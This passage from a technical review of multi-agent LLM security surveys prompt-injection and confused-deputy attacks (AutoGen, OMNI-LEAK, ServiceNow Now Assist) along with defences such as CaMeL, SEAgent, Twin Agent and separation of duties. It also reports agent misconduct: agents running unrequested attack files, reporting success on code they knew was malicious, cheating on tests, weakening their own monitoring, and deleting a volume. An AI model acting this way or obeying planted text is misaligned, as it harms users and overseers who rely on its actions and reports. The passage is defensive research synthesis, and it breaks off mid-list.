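| The service that receives the request | A payment key limited to certain operations | The service refuses whatever the key doesn't cover |

These settings can be hard to review together. *AgentFlow* (2026) gives the example of a program for OpenAI's Agents SDK that defines the tool list, the handoff to another agent, the shared session and the approval rule separately. Other frameworks express the same things in different ways. A reviewer has to combine the separate settings to work out an agent's effective authority.

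A tool list enforces only a coarse limit on what an agent can do. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for payment agents. All of them control which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether a particular call is allowed with the values the model has filled in. An agent with a refund tool can therefore choose the amount and the recipient. In a test with a simulated merchant, LangChain's normal code carried out a call that redirected the merchant's payments to an attacker's account. Stripe's keys can be limited to certain operations, but this doesn't check whether a given refund is legitimate.

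Some frameworks offer approval steps and other controls, but developers have to connect them. *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (2026), which covers LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw, warns that a framework may support such controls without enforcing them automatically.

### Why a role is not a boundary

Suppose the software company uses one of these frameworks to build its reader, editor and publisher as one program. The program loads all three credentials into its environment when it starts. Each agent is a prompt and a tool list inside the same *process*, or running program. The reader is prompted only to summarise bug reports, but the operating system doesn't use the prompt to decide what the reader can access. It treats all three agents as a single process, run by one user, with one set of keys.

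If the reader agent's only tool fetches bug reports, the tool list still prevents it from calling the publishing tool. But if it also has a tool that runs code inside the shared process, that code can read the publishing token from the environment, even if the agent's role is "reader". If the agents share a key for a service, the service can't distinguish between them, as happened with OpenAI's Artifactory.

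Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, examined how far the frameworks' defaults confine an agent. They tested LangGraph with a scripted agent so that the result wouldn't depend on whether a model misbehaved, and LangGraph executed tool calls outside the agent's assigned scope. They inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen without running an attack and found no built-in confinement in either. They point out that none of the three frameworks claims to be an authorization system. Developers have to confine agents themselves, but may assume that the framework has done it.

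Dantuluri and Sundi also simulated 2,000 cases in which an attacker took over a sub-agent. With a shared bearer token, the sub-agent could perform all 8,100 actions in the simulated environment. With a credential broker that issued a narrower token for each job, it could perform 1.5 on average. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells access controls for agents. The 8,100 figure follows from giving the shared token access to everything. The 1.5 figure is more informative because it depends on the size of the job and wouldn't grow if a company added more systems.

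### Reports that become instructions

Even when each agent has a suitable tool list, the orchestrator can recombine their access. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov tested this in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025), using AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, mostly on default settings. The AutoGen team had separate agents for reading files, browsing the web, writing code and running it.

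In each test, a user asked the team to look at a file or web page that contained text disguised as an error message. The agent that opened it reported the error. The orchestrator treated the report as genuine and tried to fix the error by having the attacker's program run. The agent that read the text had no tool for running code, but it could cause another agent to do so through the orchestrator. Triedman and colleagues identify this as an instance of Hardy's confused deputy problem.

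The researchers ran each combination of framework, model and wording ten times. Attacks using a malicious web page succeeded in 45% to 64% of runs, depending on the orchestrator. With GPT-4o-mini and AutoGen's fixed speaking order, they succeeded every time, so fixing the order in advance did not prevent the attack. Ordinary prompt injections, tested for comparison, almost never worked. GPT-4o never ran the malicious program when a user openly asked for it, but complied much more often when the request arrived in a report from another agent.

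Refusals by individual agents didn't reliably stop the group. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write a malicious program. The file-reading agent then wrote one itself, with a comment warning that nobody should run it, and the code-running agent ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised that the code was malicious but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to run the code. Neither framework had a rule that made one agent's refusal or warning binding on the others.

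In one run, a team of AutoGen agents finished describing a harmless file, then explored the folder without being asked, found one of the researchers' attack files and ran it. The file misled the agents, but the failure is harder to blame on an outsider because it began with their unrequested search.

### Newer models and a database with access control

Triedman and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all now several generations old. Later models vary widely. Mellafe Zuvic reports a comparison of 27 models in which cheaper models attempted an unauthorised action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for the leading ones. GPT-4o-mini attempted it every time and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. But Gemini 3.1 Pro followed hostile instructions in the GitHub workflow tests described earlier, so a perfect score in one test doesn't show that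 a model is safe in another.

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) used an orchestrator that directed one agent to query a staff database and another to send emails. Unlike the 2025 study, it based the database agent's access on the user's privileges. When an ordinary employee used the system, the agent couldn't read the private table or even learn that it existed. This check was enforced, so no wording could get an attacker past it directly.

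The attacker instead left text in the public table and waited for someone with more access to ask a routine question. The database agent read the text while working for that user, collected the private data and prompted the orchestrator to have it emailed out. The access control worked as designed, because the user was entitled to see the data.

Naik and colleagues ran 3,000 trials on each of five models. GPT-4.1-mini leaked the data about once in every four to nine queries. OpenAI's o4-mini almost never leaked it, and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. However, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes failed in a variation without the email agent, in which the attacker's text asked for the data to be copied into the public table. Naik and colleagues calculate that even one leak per 500 queries could expose the data within five days at a company of 100 people.

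Using the strongest model as the orchestrator didn't protect the group. When Claude Sonnet 4 directed agents running on GPT-4.1-mini, the attack succeeded about once in every 6 to 16 queries. The weaker model had paraphrased the hostile text, so the orchestrator never received the original wording, which it might have recognized as an attack. When the models were swapped, the attack never succeeded in four of six configurations. This suggests that the agent that reads outside text needs the more resistant model, although protecting the private data would still depend on a model following its intended instructions.

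### Agents that enlist each other at ServiceNow

A similar problem appeared in Now Assist, a commercial product from ServiceNow, whose software many companies use to handle support tickets. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni published research by Aaron Costello on Now Assist's agents. If one agent can't finish a job, a component called the Orchestrator searches for another that can. By default, agents on the same channel join the same team and become discoverable to each other. AppOmni says administrators often don't realise this.

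Costello deployed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents on a channel that only an administrator could use. One categorised support tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. Costello then created a user who could file tickets but couldn't read other people's, and that user filed a ticket with hostile text in its description. When the administrator asked for help with the ticket, the first agent called the second, which copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the one the user had filed.

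The second agent used the administrator's privileges. By default, Now Assist agents run with the privileges of whoever started the interaction, regardless of whose text they are reading. ServiceNow's access rules would have blocked the hostile user from reading the confidential ticket, but they allowed the agent's request because it appeared to come from the administrator. The platform gave the administrator's authority to each agent that joined the task, so no agent had to steal a credential.

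ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. Costello partly agrees, telling The Hacker News (2025) that "it isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior". Companies want agents that can find help, but an administrator who adds a harmless agent and a powerful one to the same channel also gives the first a way to use the second by default.

AppOmni recommends putting agents into separate teams by task. The Orchestrator then can't find a powerful agent on behalf of a harmless one, whatever the model reads. AppOmni also recommends requiring a person to approve each use of a tool that changes records or sends email. This approval would help only if the administrator noticed that copying one ticket into another had nothing to do with the request.

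### Contexts and credentials that pass between tasks

The powerful agent at ServiceNow already existed, but other orchestrators create new agents as they work, and these can inherit much of what their parent has. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) found in *When Child Inherits* that a sub-agent started by OpenClaw can fall back on its parent's stored logins. By default, it also receives every tool except four for managing sessions, so a sub-agent created to summarise a document can run shell commands. It may also receive the parent's conversation, including any hostile text, which it keeps even if the parent later deletes it.

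Cai and colleagues demonstrated the problems on OpenClaw and reproduced them with models from five other vendors. They also examined Hermes and Agent Zero, two frameworks that start sub-agents only for specific tasks. Those sub-agents begin from a prepared prompt, so hostile text reaches them only if the prompt includes it.

Pirch and colleagues found little separation between tasks even within a single agent. An operating system gives each program its own memory, so one program can't read another's data unless they have an explicit way to exchange it. In OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, by contrast, successive tools put their results into the same model context, where one tool's output can affect how the agent uses the next. They found "no deliberate isolation policy" in any of the four. An agent may lose some old material when it shortens a long conversation, but only to save space.

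They prepared 16 attacks and allowed three attempts at each, though a few attacks didn't apply to every agent. OpenClaw failed all 16. IronClaw, which its developers designed for security, failed seven of the 12 that applied to it. In every agent, one user could obtain another user's data, and an outsider could get the agent to message people it had no reason to contact. IronClaw's results changed little when its model was swapped for Gemini 2.5 or GPT-5.5, which suggests the weakness lay mainly in the design around the model.

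The sandboxes did protect credentials. Attempts to read environment variables and stored credentials worked on OpenClaw, which doesn't use a sandbox by default, and failed on the other three. But NemoClaw's sandbox surrounds the whole agent, so it doesn't separate the users and tasks inside. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool call a fresh context that contains only the data it needs, with defined inputs and outputs. A pipeline could give each stage the same kind of context.

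### Rules that follow a request through several agents

If one agent can act through another, a check on the second agent alone may miss where the request came from. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, try to solve this with a system called SEAgent. They start from a strict definition of escalation. If $T_q$ is the smallest set of actions needed to fulfil a user's request $q$, then an agent escalates its privileges whenever it takes an action $\tau$ such that

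$$\tau \notin T_q$$

The actions include messages to other agents as well as tool calls. Ji and colleagues identify five sources of escalation:

- a malicious user's request
- hostile text in a tool's output
- hostile text in a database that the agent consults
- a message that gets another agent to misuse its access
- an untrusted agent that misuses its own tools

Nobody knows $T_q$ in advance, so SEAgent approximates it with *mandatory access control*, in which individual programs cannot override a central policy. Someone first labels the parts of the system. A tool's label records, for instance, whether the tool reads or changes things and how sensitive it is, while an agent's label records whether the agent comes from a trusted source. As the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph showing which agents have passed information to which others. Before a tool runs, ordinary software checks the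 path leading to it against the policy.

In one example, a user installs a third-party web search agent in a home that also has a smart lock agent. The search agent has no tool for the lock, but it can get the front door opened by sending a request to the lock agent. SEAgent blocks this because the path to a highly sensitive tool begins with an untrusted agent. A check of the lock agent alone would have shown only a trusted agent using its own tool.

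On AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt injection tests, attacks succeeded 39% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. No attacks succeeded against SEAgent on a second set, InjecAgent, either. SEAgent wrongly blocked about 5% of harmless tasks that needed three or more tools and none of the simpler ones. With its memory component switched on, SEAgent was about as accurate as an unprotected agent on one-tool tasks, less accurate on two-tool tasks (50% against 74%), and more accurate on tasks that needed three or more tools (78% against 67%).

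Those results come from single agents. For attacks that pass from one agent to another, Ji and colleagues give only worked examples, such as the smart lock. They also ran a larger multi-agent test, but without the labels and policies, so it measured speed and task performance, not security. The single-agent results also depend on accurate labels, which a model drafted and people corrected.

### A separate identity for each agent

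SEAgent tracks requests inside the agent system. Agyn, an open-source platform for running agents, also lets services outside an agent check which agent is calling. In *Agyn*, Benkovich and Valkov (2026) explain that when an agent starts, it receives its own *certificate*, a digital identity document that other programs can verify. Agyn deletes the identity when the agent stops. A service identifies the caller before processing the request, and the network blocks every connection that a policy hasn't explicitly permitted.

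Agyn also splits each agent across several containers. One runs the agent's main program, which calls the model. Others run the tools, each with its own files and processes. Agyn puts a secret only into the container that needs it, usually a tool's, and never into the one that runs the main program. As in OpenSSH, the agent can call the tool but can't read the tool's key.

With this design, the software company's reader, editor and publisher would be separate programs with separate identities. The publisher's tool container would hold the registry's upload key, and the network could block the reader from contacting that container. The block wouldn't depend on the contents of either model's prompt.

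Benkovich and Valkov, who work for the company behind Agyn, claim that even a compromised model can't leak credentials or reach unauthorised services. They describe the architecture but report no test attacks on it, so the claim is untested. They also list unfinished work, including finer limits on some connections and wider coverage for the permission system.

### If the orchestrator misbehaves

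Separate identities limit what the workers can do to each other, but they do less to limit an orchestrator that the workers obey. If an orchestrator $o$ directs workers $s_1, \ldots, s_n$ that carry out its requests without a check, its effective authority is

$$E(o) = G(o) \cup C(o) \cup E(s_1) \cup \cdots \cup E(s_n)$$

An orchestrator that holds no keys can still do everything its workers can do between them. A misbehaving orchestrator could direct the editor to make an unwanted change and the publisher to make an unwanted release, and each worker would use its own credential for its usual job.

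Most of the defences above guard against outsiders. Ji and colleagues explicitly assume that agents don't escalate their privileges unless hostile input prompts them to. If a trusted orchestrator oversteps its task without having read any untrusted text, most of SEAgent's published rules don't apply, and SEAgent allows any action that no rule covers. One rule would still block sensitive personal data from being emailed, regardless of who suggested sending it.

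Another common safeguard lets a parent agent pass on only access it already has. Cai and colleagues propose a registry that would enforce this for new sub-agents, and Dantuluri and Sundi's broker narrows the access at each handover. This stops a sub-agent from gaining more access than its parent, but the agent at the top must then start with all the access its workers will need. If that agent is a model, the rule concentrates access in the component the company most needs to limit.

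Agyn avoids this by using ordinary software as its orchestrator. When a message arrives, the software works out which agent should handle it, fetches that agent's secrets and requests its certificate. The company defines the agents in files that its staff can review, so a lead agent doesn't need to hold the publisher's key to involve the publisher. Anyone who took over the orchestrator could still presumably obtain every agent's secrets, as OpenAI's agents did after taking over the machines behind Artifactory.

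A model can still lead other agents on Agyn, because agents can start conversations with each other. The worker's certificate identifies the worker to a service, but not necessarily the agent that asked it to make the call. Tokens that record the whole chain of requests can identify that agent. Even with these tokens, someone has to decide which requests the lead agent may make.

Checks on individual calls work regardless of why the orchestrator makes the calls. Mellafe Zuvic built one called ScopeGate, which compares each call with limits set by a human operator, such as a list of verified accounts and a maximum payment. It refused all 48 prepared attempts to get around it and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that learned from earlier refusals. An early version accepted an invalid payment amount, but the tests exposed the error and Mellafe Zuvic fixed it. The models must have no influence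 over the limits, because an orchestrator that could edit the list of accounts could approve its own payments.

If the publisher needs an employee's consent for each release, that consent should also come directly from the employee's approval system. An orchestrator relaying the consent could make it up, and a worker might accept it, just as one of OpenAI's agents treated another's "GO" as permission.

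None of these studies put a misbehaving model in charge of a team of agents. The closest evidence comes from the scripted tests by Dantuluri and Sundi and by Mellafe Zuvic, since a check receives the same tool call whether an attacker or the model chose it. Those tests show that software can refuse calls that its rules forbid. A misbehaving orchestrator could still make permitted calls, such as issuing a refund the customer hadn't requested, to a verified account and below the limit.

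## Separating the planner, the reader and the approver

A single model usually judges whether a refund below the payment limit is deserved. It reads the customer's message, decides what to do and makes the tool call. Several research systems divide this work as well as the credentials. One model plans and another reads untrusted text. In some designs, a separate party must approve an action before it runs, much as GitHub uses a separate job to apply an agent's proposals.

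### The two-model pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into two models and a controller, which is ordinary software. A *privileged* model, the planner, takes the user's request and chooses actions. A *quarantined* model, the reader, handles emails, web pages and anything else an outsider might have written. The reader has no tools, and Willison advises designers to assume it could "go rogue at any moment". The controller runs the actions and passes data between the models.

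If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, for example, the planner sends the controller a command to fetch the email and store it under a label, then another to summarize whatever that label holds. The controller passes the text to the reader, stores the summary under a second label and signals to the planner only that the summary is ready. The planner then sends a command to show the user the contents of the second label. A hostile email can spoil the summary, but its text never reaches the planner, which chooses the actions.

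Willison allows one exception: the planner may see the reader's answer if it is one of a fixed set of categories, because the controller can check that. *L3M* (Eisenach, George et al., 2026), a system developed at Amazon for running agents, applies this to sorting bug reports. A program gives the report to a new agent with no project files or network access and asks whether the report describes a particular kind of fault. The program accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear", and treats any other reply as "unclear". A hostile report can therefore pass at most $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6, bits of information to the agent that acts on the answer, provided that timing and failures reveal nothing more. The answer can still be wrong, and it is too short for some jobs. The software company's editor, for example, needs more than one word to fix a bug.

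Willison called the proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one mistake in the controller could let hostile text through to the planner. It also treats everything the user types as trusted, so a user who pastes a stranger's text into a request bypasses the protection.

### How CaMeL checks a request

Two years later, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) identified a gap in the pattern and introduced CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system designed to close it. Willison (2025) goes through the paper's example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address. The planner can't read the notes, so it leaves the reader to find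 the address. If an attacker has planted text in the notes, the reader may return the attacker's address instead. The controller then sends the document there, even though the plan was correct.

In the effective-authority formula, the reader has no grants and can read no credentials, but it has an unchecked deputy, the controller, which will send the document to any address the reader supplies.

CaMeL adds a check at that point. Its planner writes the task as a short program in a restricted version of the Python language, and an *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, carries out the program. The request about Bob goes through these steps:

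1. The planner sees only the user's request. It writes a program that fetches the notes, extracts the two details, fetches the document and sends it.
2. The interpreter fetches the notes and attaches tags that record where they came from and who may read them.
3. The reader receives the notes and returns a document name and an email address. It can't call any tools.
4. The interpreter stores both values with tags inherited from the notes.
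5. The interpreter fetches the document. Before sending it, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the tool, the values and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

A policy might allow email only to addresses that the user already trusts. The interpreter would then send the document to Bob if his address is trusted, but if the address were an attacker's, it would refuse the call or ask the user. The interpreter enforces this check even if the planted text has completely misled the reader. It also makes all the tool calls, so neither model needs the credentials for the user's email or files.

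Asking the user for approval gives less protection because, as the CaMeL paper acknowledges in a passage Willison quotes, people who receive too many questions may approve everything. Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) expect this to produce inconsistent and duplicated rules in organisations with hundreds of tools.

### What CaMeL gave up

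Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL originally completed 67% of tasks on AgentDojo. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all the attacks while performing about as well as other agents.

Later tests confirmed CaMeL's security but found a much larger loss of usefulness. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. In *Kairos* (2026), enforcing CaMeL's policies on one of the models tested cut the attack success rate from 28.3% to 0.4%, but also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 87.0% to 40.4%. The scores vary with the model and the settings, so the original 67% isn't a reliable guide to other setups. Both papers present rival designs, but their results agree.

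The policies account for part of the loss. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning them on halves the number of AgentDojo banking tasks that CaMeL completes. If a developer leaves them off, the assistant is more useful but could still send Bob's document to the wrong address.

Planning without seeing any results is also difficult because the planner needs the format of each tool's output in advance, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found when it extended CaMeL to several agents. An ordinary agent can work out the structure from the output, but CaMeL's planner has to write code for data it will never see. Developers can deal with this by adding the formats to the tool descriptions once.

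A changing computer screen is harder to plan for. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) has the planner write a complete program in advance, with branches for what might appear on the screen. The paper found that successful plans for computer tasks gathered information and checked their assumptions before acting.

### Twin Agent: a short hint at each step

Even a plan with many branches can be a poor fit for long tasks. An agent fixing a bug, for example, runs the program, sees how it fails, forms a theory and tries again. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, July 2026) argues that a plan written at the start can't use what the agent learns along the way. Its design keeps reading separate from acting but drops the fixed plan.

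The Explore Agent reads untrusted material but can't take privileged actions. Those are left to the Safe Agent, which can't see the untrusted material. At each step, the Explore Agent looks at what the Safe Agent has done so far and may send it a short hint about what to do next. Software limits the hint to 100 characters in the coding tests and 200 on AgentDojo. Because the Explore Agent has seen the Safe Agent's history, the hint needs to contain only the detail required for the next action.

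In the coding tests, the bug report was the untrusted material. The Safe Agent never saw it, but could read and change the code, run commands and see their output.

Hu and colleagues chose a length limit because they had found that attacks on the strongest recent models tend to need long passages of text. An AI detector also screens each hint, and the Safe Agent's instructions tell it to treat hints as information, not commands. The length limit is enforced, but whether the Safe Agent resists a hostile message that fits within it depends on the models.

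| Test and model | Design | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | No defence | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | Two agents with no communication | 0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | No defence | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |

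The two agents that couldn't communicate fixed nothing because the one that could change the code never learned what the bug was. CaMeL's score is slightly low because Hu and colleagues gave its planner three attempts at a program instead of the usual ten, but they put its score in the original paper at only about 35%. Twin Agent's average doesn't show its loss on AgentDojo's tasks for the messaging service Slack, where it completed 66.7%, compared with 90.5% for the undefended agent, though it did better on the other three groups. It cost about twice as much to run as an ordinary coding agent.

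Those attacks weren't designed for Twin Agent, so Hu and colleagues tried a stronger one, in which text in the bug report told the Explore Agent to pass on a hint the attacker had written. In separate tests, the Explore Agent complied every time. In complete tasks, the detector let hostile hints through in 57 of 232 cases, and the Safe Agent carried out the harmful action in 11 of those 57, or 4.7% of all cases. None of the 11 attacks worked again when repeated five times each. Hu and colleagues still count any success as a security failure, and they offer no formal guarantee.

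Raising the length limit made the agent more useful but also more vulnerable, because one hundred characters can hold a short instruction. L3M's three permitted answers, "yes", "no" and "unclear", are too restrictive to carry an instruction, but an agent could hardly fix a bug with only those answers.

### When one agent may not finish the job

The designs so far limit what the planner reads. *Separation of duties* requires that whoever proposes a sensitive action can't also approve it, so the planner can't complete one alone. Companies have long used this rule for payments, and it resembles Saltzer and Schroeder's lock that needs two keys.

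Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, applies it to agents by dividing the work among four roles:

- The planner drafts an action.
- The policy gate, ordinary software with 17 rules, allows the action, refuses it or asks a person.
- The executor holds the privileges and runs only approved actions.
- The auditor reviews the log afterwards.

The agent can't change the gate, its rules or the log. Jing assumes that the agent itself is the adversary, so the design covers both an agent misled by an outsider and one that misbehaves on its own.

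An approval in this system works like a credential. It covers the exact contents of one file, and the executor accepts it only once. Jing added both restrictions after tests exposed problems. The gate originally approved a description of the action, so the agent could change the file between approval and execution. Checking the file again just before running it let the system block 90.3% of such tampering, up from 61.3%. A later test showed that the executor would accept an approval the agent had already used.

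The main test used 117 dangerous actions disguised to get past the rules. When the agent ran commands directly, 98.3% succeeded. A simple gate reduced this to 43.6%, and the full set of roles reduced it to 30.8%. Putting the executor in a sandbox reduced it to 7.7% by stopping many actions that the gate had wrongly approved.

The sandbox also caused the complete system to refuse 6 of 54 harmless tasks (11.1%), because it blocked work in places where the gate allowed it. A developer could probably avoid some of these refusals by giving the gate and the sandbox the same limits.

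The 7.7% figure comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing tried a subset of the actions on the real sandbox, 5 of 66 (7.6%) took effect. But the simulation had predicted that different actions would succeed, so the similar rates are weaker evidence of its accuracy than they seem. All the tests ran on one Windows computer.

Jing compares the system with simply telling a model to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. Jing counts a request for approval as letting the action through, on the assumption that an agent working alone would approve its own request. By this count, three models let through between 89.8% and 100% of the disguised actions in a smaller sample. The count is harsh, because if a person were answering, a model that asked would be following its instructions.

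Still, the assumption points to a real danger in pipelines. According to an industry analysis that Jing quotes, people can't approve their own requests, but "Agents can, by routing through each other." For example, a planner might be able to start an approver, write its instructions and choose what evidence it sees. The approval would then add little to the planner's decision, even though two agents had taken part. Jing didn't test agents that cooperate to get around the rules.

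The auditor needs the same independence from the agents it checks. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring. A protected log can also fail for ordinary reasons. Jing's log lost 31% of its records when eight programs wrote to it at once, a fault Jing later fixed.

### Writing, approving and running in L3M

L3M applies separation of duties to software that agents write. One party writes a file but can't run it. Another approves its exact contents by recording a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, so any later edit cancels the approval. A third runs the approved file but can't alter it, and can save results only in a new folder.

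For ordinary build scripts, the approver is a person, and L3M gives agents no way to issue the approval. Developers can also divide the work between a builder agent, which writes and compiles a program, and a runner agent. The agent that supervises them passes the finished program to the runner by its hash. Hostile text might make the builder produce harmful code, but the builder can't run it. Compiling can execute some code, so Eisenach and colleagues also put the build in a sandbox without network access.

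Developers can use the same approach to protect private data. One agent reads the company's source code but has no internet access. Another searches the web but sees only the messages that the first one sends. If $S$ is the private source code, $E$ is everything the researching agent sends out and $Z$ is the public information available, a message of $k$ bytes limits the leak to

$$I(S;E \mid Z) \leq 8k \text{ bits}$$

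where $I$ measures how much $E$ reveals about $S$. The limit holds however many web pages the second agent visits. But the message must have a fixed length, and nothing else may carry information between the agents, including the timing of messages. L3M doesn't yet enforce such a limit.

L3M also has an AI reviewer for actions it cannot undo or confine in advance. The reviewer has no tools. It reads the proposed call and the agent's reason, then judges whether the call is safe. If the reviewer objects, the agent can withdraw the call, find another way to do the work or defend its choice. If the two still disagree after another round, a person decides, or L3M applies an answer the person set beforehand.

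Eisenach and colleagues say that this review is "not a boundary". The boundary consists of tokens that L3M creates from each agent's permissions and checks whenever a tool acts. An agent can't make its own tokens, so persuading the reviewer doesn't give it new permissions.

In a test on 37 computer tasks, having the reviewer check shell commands led to about 85% more model calls without clearly changing how many tasks the agent completed. Only 2.4% of reviewed calls ended in a disagreement that a person would have had to settle. When the reviewer initially objected, about nine in ten second rounds ended in a "safe" verdict. The agent may have had good explanations, but a misbehaving agent could also write a convincing defence, and the test didn't measure how often the reviewer would catch such an agent.

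### Is a second copy of the model independent?

By default, L3M's reviewer is a smaller model than the agent it checks, but it can be the agent's own model if the developer hasn't configured a smaller one. Using the same model makes it more likely that both will make the same mistake. Let $A$ mean that the planner proposes a harmful action and $B$ that the approver accepts it. The chance that both happen is

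$$P(A \cap B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)$$

If the planner proposes a harmful action once in 100 tasks and the approver misses one in 100 of those proposals, a harmful action gets through once in 10,000 tasks. This calculation requires the approver's miss rate on the harmful actions that this planner actually proposes. If the approver shares the planner's blind spots, it could miss most of them even if it scores well on other tests.

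*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) gives some evidence about how copies of a model behave when they work together. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions told agents not to write code just to pass the test and to report any task they couldn't complete. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

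Most of the experiments used copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Seeing a cheat influenced the agents, but a third of the team agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Vaid traced this to a statement in the instructions that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

The 94% figure describes agents writing code, not approvers built on the same model. In a separate experiment, Vaid also used GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. So using the same model for both jobs doesn't automatically produce false approvals, at least when the rule is clear and the cheat is visible in the code. A flaw hidden in a software release could be harder to spot, and the AI reviewer in the GitHub tests described earlier missed several.

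Even this accurate reviewer didn't stop the cheating from spreading. The rejected cheats stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. A pipeline should probably keep rejected work away from other agents, though Vaid hasn't tested whether removing it would stop the spread.

Earlier approvals could also influence an approver, which might treat them as evidence of what the company allows. Vaid didn't test this directly, but among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, close to the comparison group's 32%. It therefore seems sensible to start each approval in a fresh context that contains the rule and the proposed action but not the planner's conversation. The approver should also get important evidence directly from its source.

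Using a different model may also help. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A company would have to test its own combination of models, including on harmful actions that the planner produced.

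### If the planner is the one misbehaving

The two-model designs protect a trusted planner from malicious text. They offer less protection if the planner itself misbehaves, though some of CaMeL's policies would still restrict it, depending on what they check. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an extension of CaMeL that treats anything the planner writes directly into its program as trusted. A rule against sending documents to addresses from untrusted sources would therefore allow an address the planner had made up, but a fixed list of permitted recipients would block it.

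CaMeL's tracking also has gaps that a misbehaving planner could use. Garby and colleagues found that when private information affects whether a program changes a value, leaving the value unchanged can reveal some of that information, but CaMeL doesn't mark the unchanged value as private. The planner could include such a step because it writes the program, but an outsider whose text reaches only the reader couldn't. Garby and colleagues built their own agent on a language whose tracking they proved sound.

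CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before any tool runs. In one example, a company forbids its agent to disconnect a computer from the network without the incident response team's approval. CaMeLoT rejects any plan that skips this approval, whatever the planner's reason, but the team itself must still give the approval.

Planning first may also prevent some improvised misbehaviour. The PocketOS agent ran into a credential problem partway through its task and decided to delete a volume. A planner that had to write its whole program first would have had less opportunity to react this way. But CaMeL lets the planner try again after an error, and Twin Agent's Safe Agent chooses each action as it goes.

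| Check | Would it bind a misbehaving planner? |
|---|---|
| Hiding outside text from the planner | No |
| Limiting the length of hints | No, because the planner can act without a hint |
| Checking whether a value came from an untrusted source | Not if the planner wrote the value itself |
| Allowing only listed recipients | Yes, but it could still send them something harmful |
| Requiring approval from a separate party | Yes, if the planner can't issue or fake the approval |
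| Running only the exact file that was approved | Yes, but the approver might accept a harmful file |
| Asking an AI reviewer | Only if the reviewer recognises the problem |

*Bounded Agents* (2026) inserts the harmful tool calls directly, so its results, like those of the scripted framework tests described earlier, don't depend on the model's choices. However, the inserted calls come from AgentDojo's attacks, and a misbehaving planner might choose different ones.

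For the software company, the most useful division would be between preparing a release and approving it. An employee could approve one exact version, and the publisher's software could refuse to upload anything else. The planner could still submit a harmful version, so the employee would need to examine the actual changes, not just the planner's summary.

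## Keeping keys outside the sandbox: credential brokers

An employee's approval would offer little protection if the planner could read the upload key, because the planner could then publish a version without going through the publisher, as the attacker did at Cline. Many agent products now prevent this with credential brokers, which keep the real keys outside the sandbox and add them to approved requests. GitHub's Agentic Workflows has two, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Docker, NVIDIA and Vercel all offer them. Brokers have spread faster than the designs that separate planning from reading. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar found that no mainstream agent harness had adopted CaMeL or the dual-model pattern.

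However, the 2026 survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* reports that many frameworks still guide developers to store keys as unencrypted environment variables.

### One request through a broker

Suppose the software company's editor runs a program that fetches a bug report from GitHub. In the sandboxes that OpenAI, Docker and NVIDIA offer, the request would go roughly like this:

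1. Before the agent starts, the operator gives the broker a GitHub token and a list of addresses where the broker may use it. The sandbox gets an environment variable with the usual name, but its value is a *placeholder*, a string that GitHub wouldn't accept.
2. The model asks to run the program. The program reads the placeholder and puts it in the request where the token would normally go.
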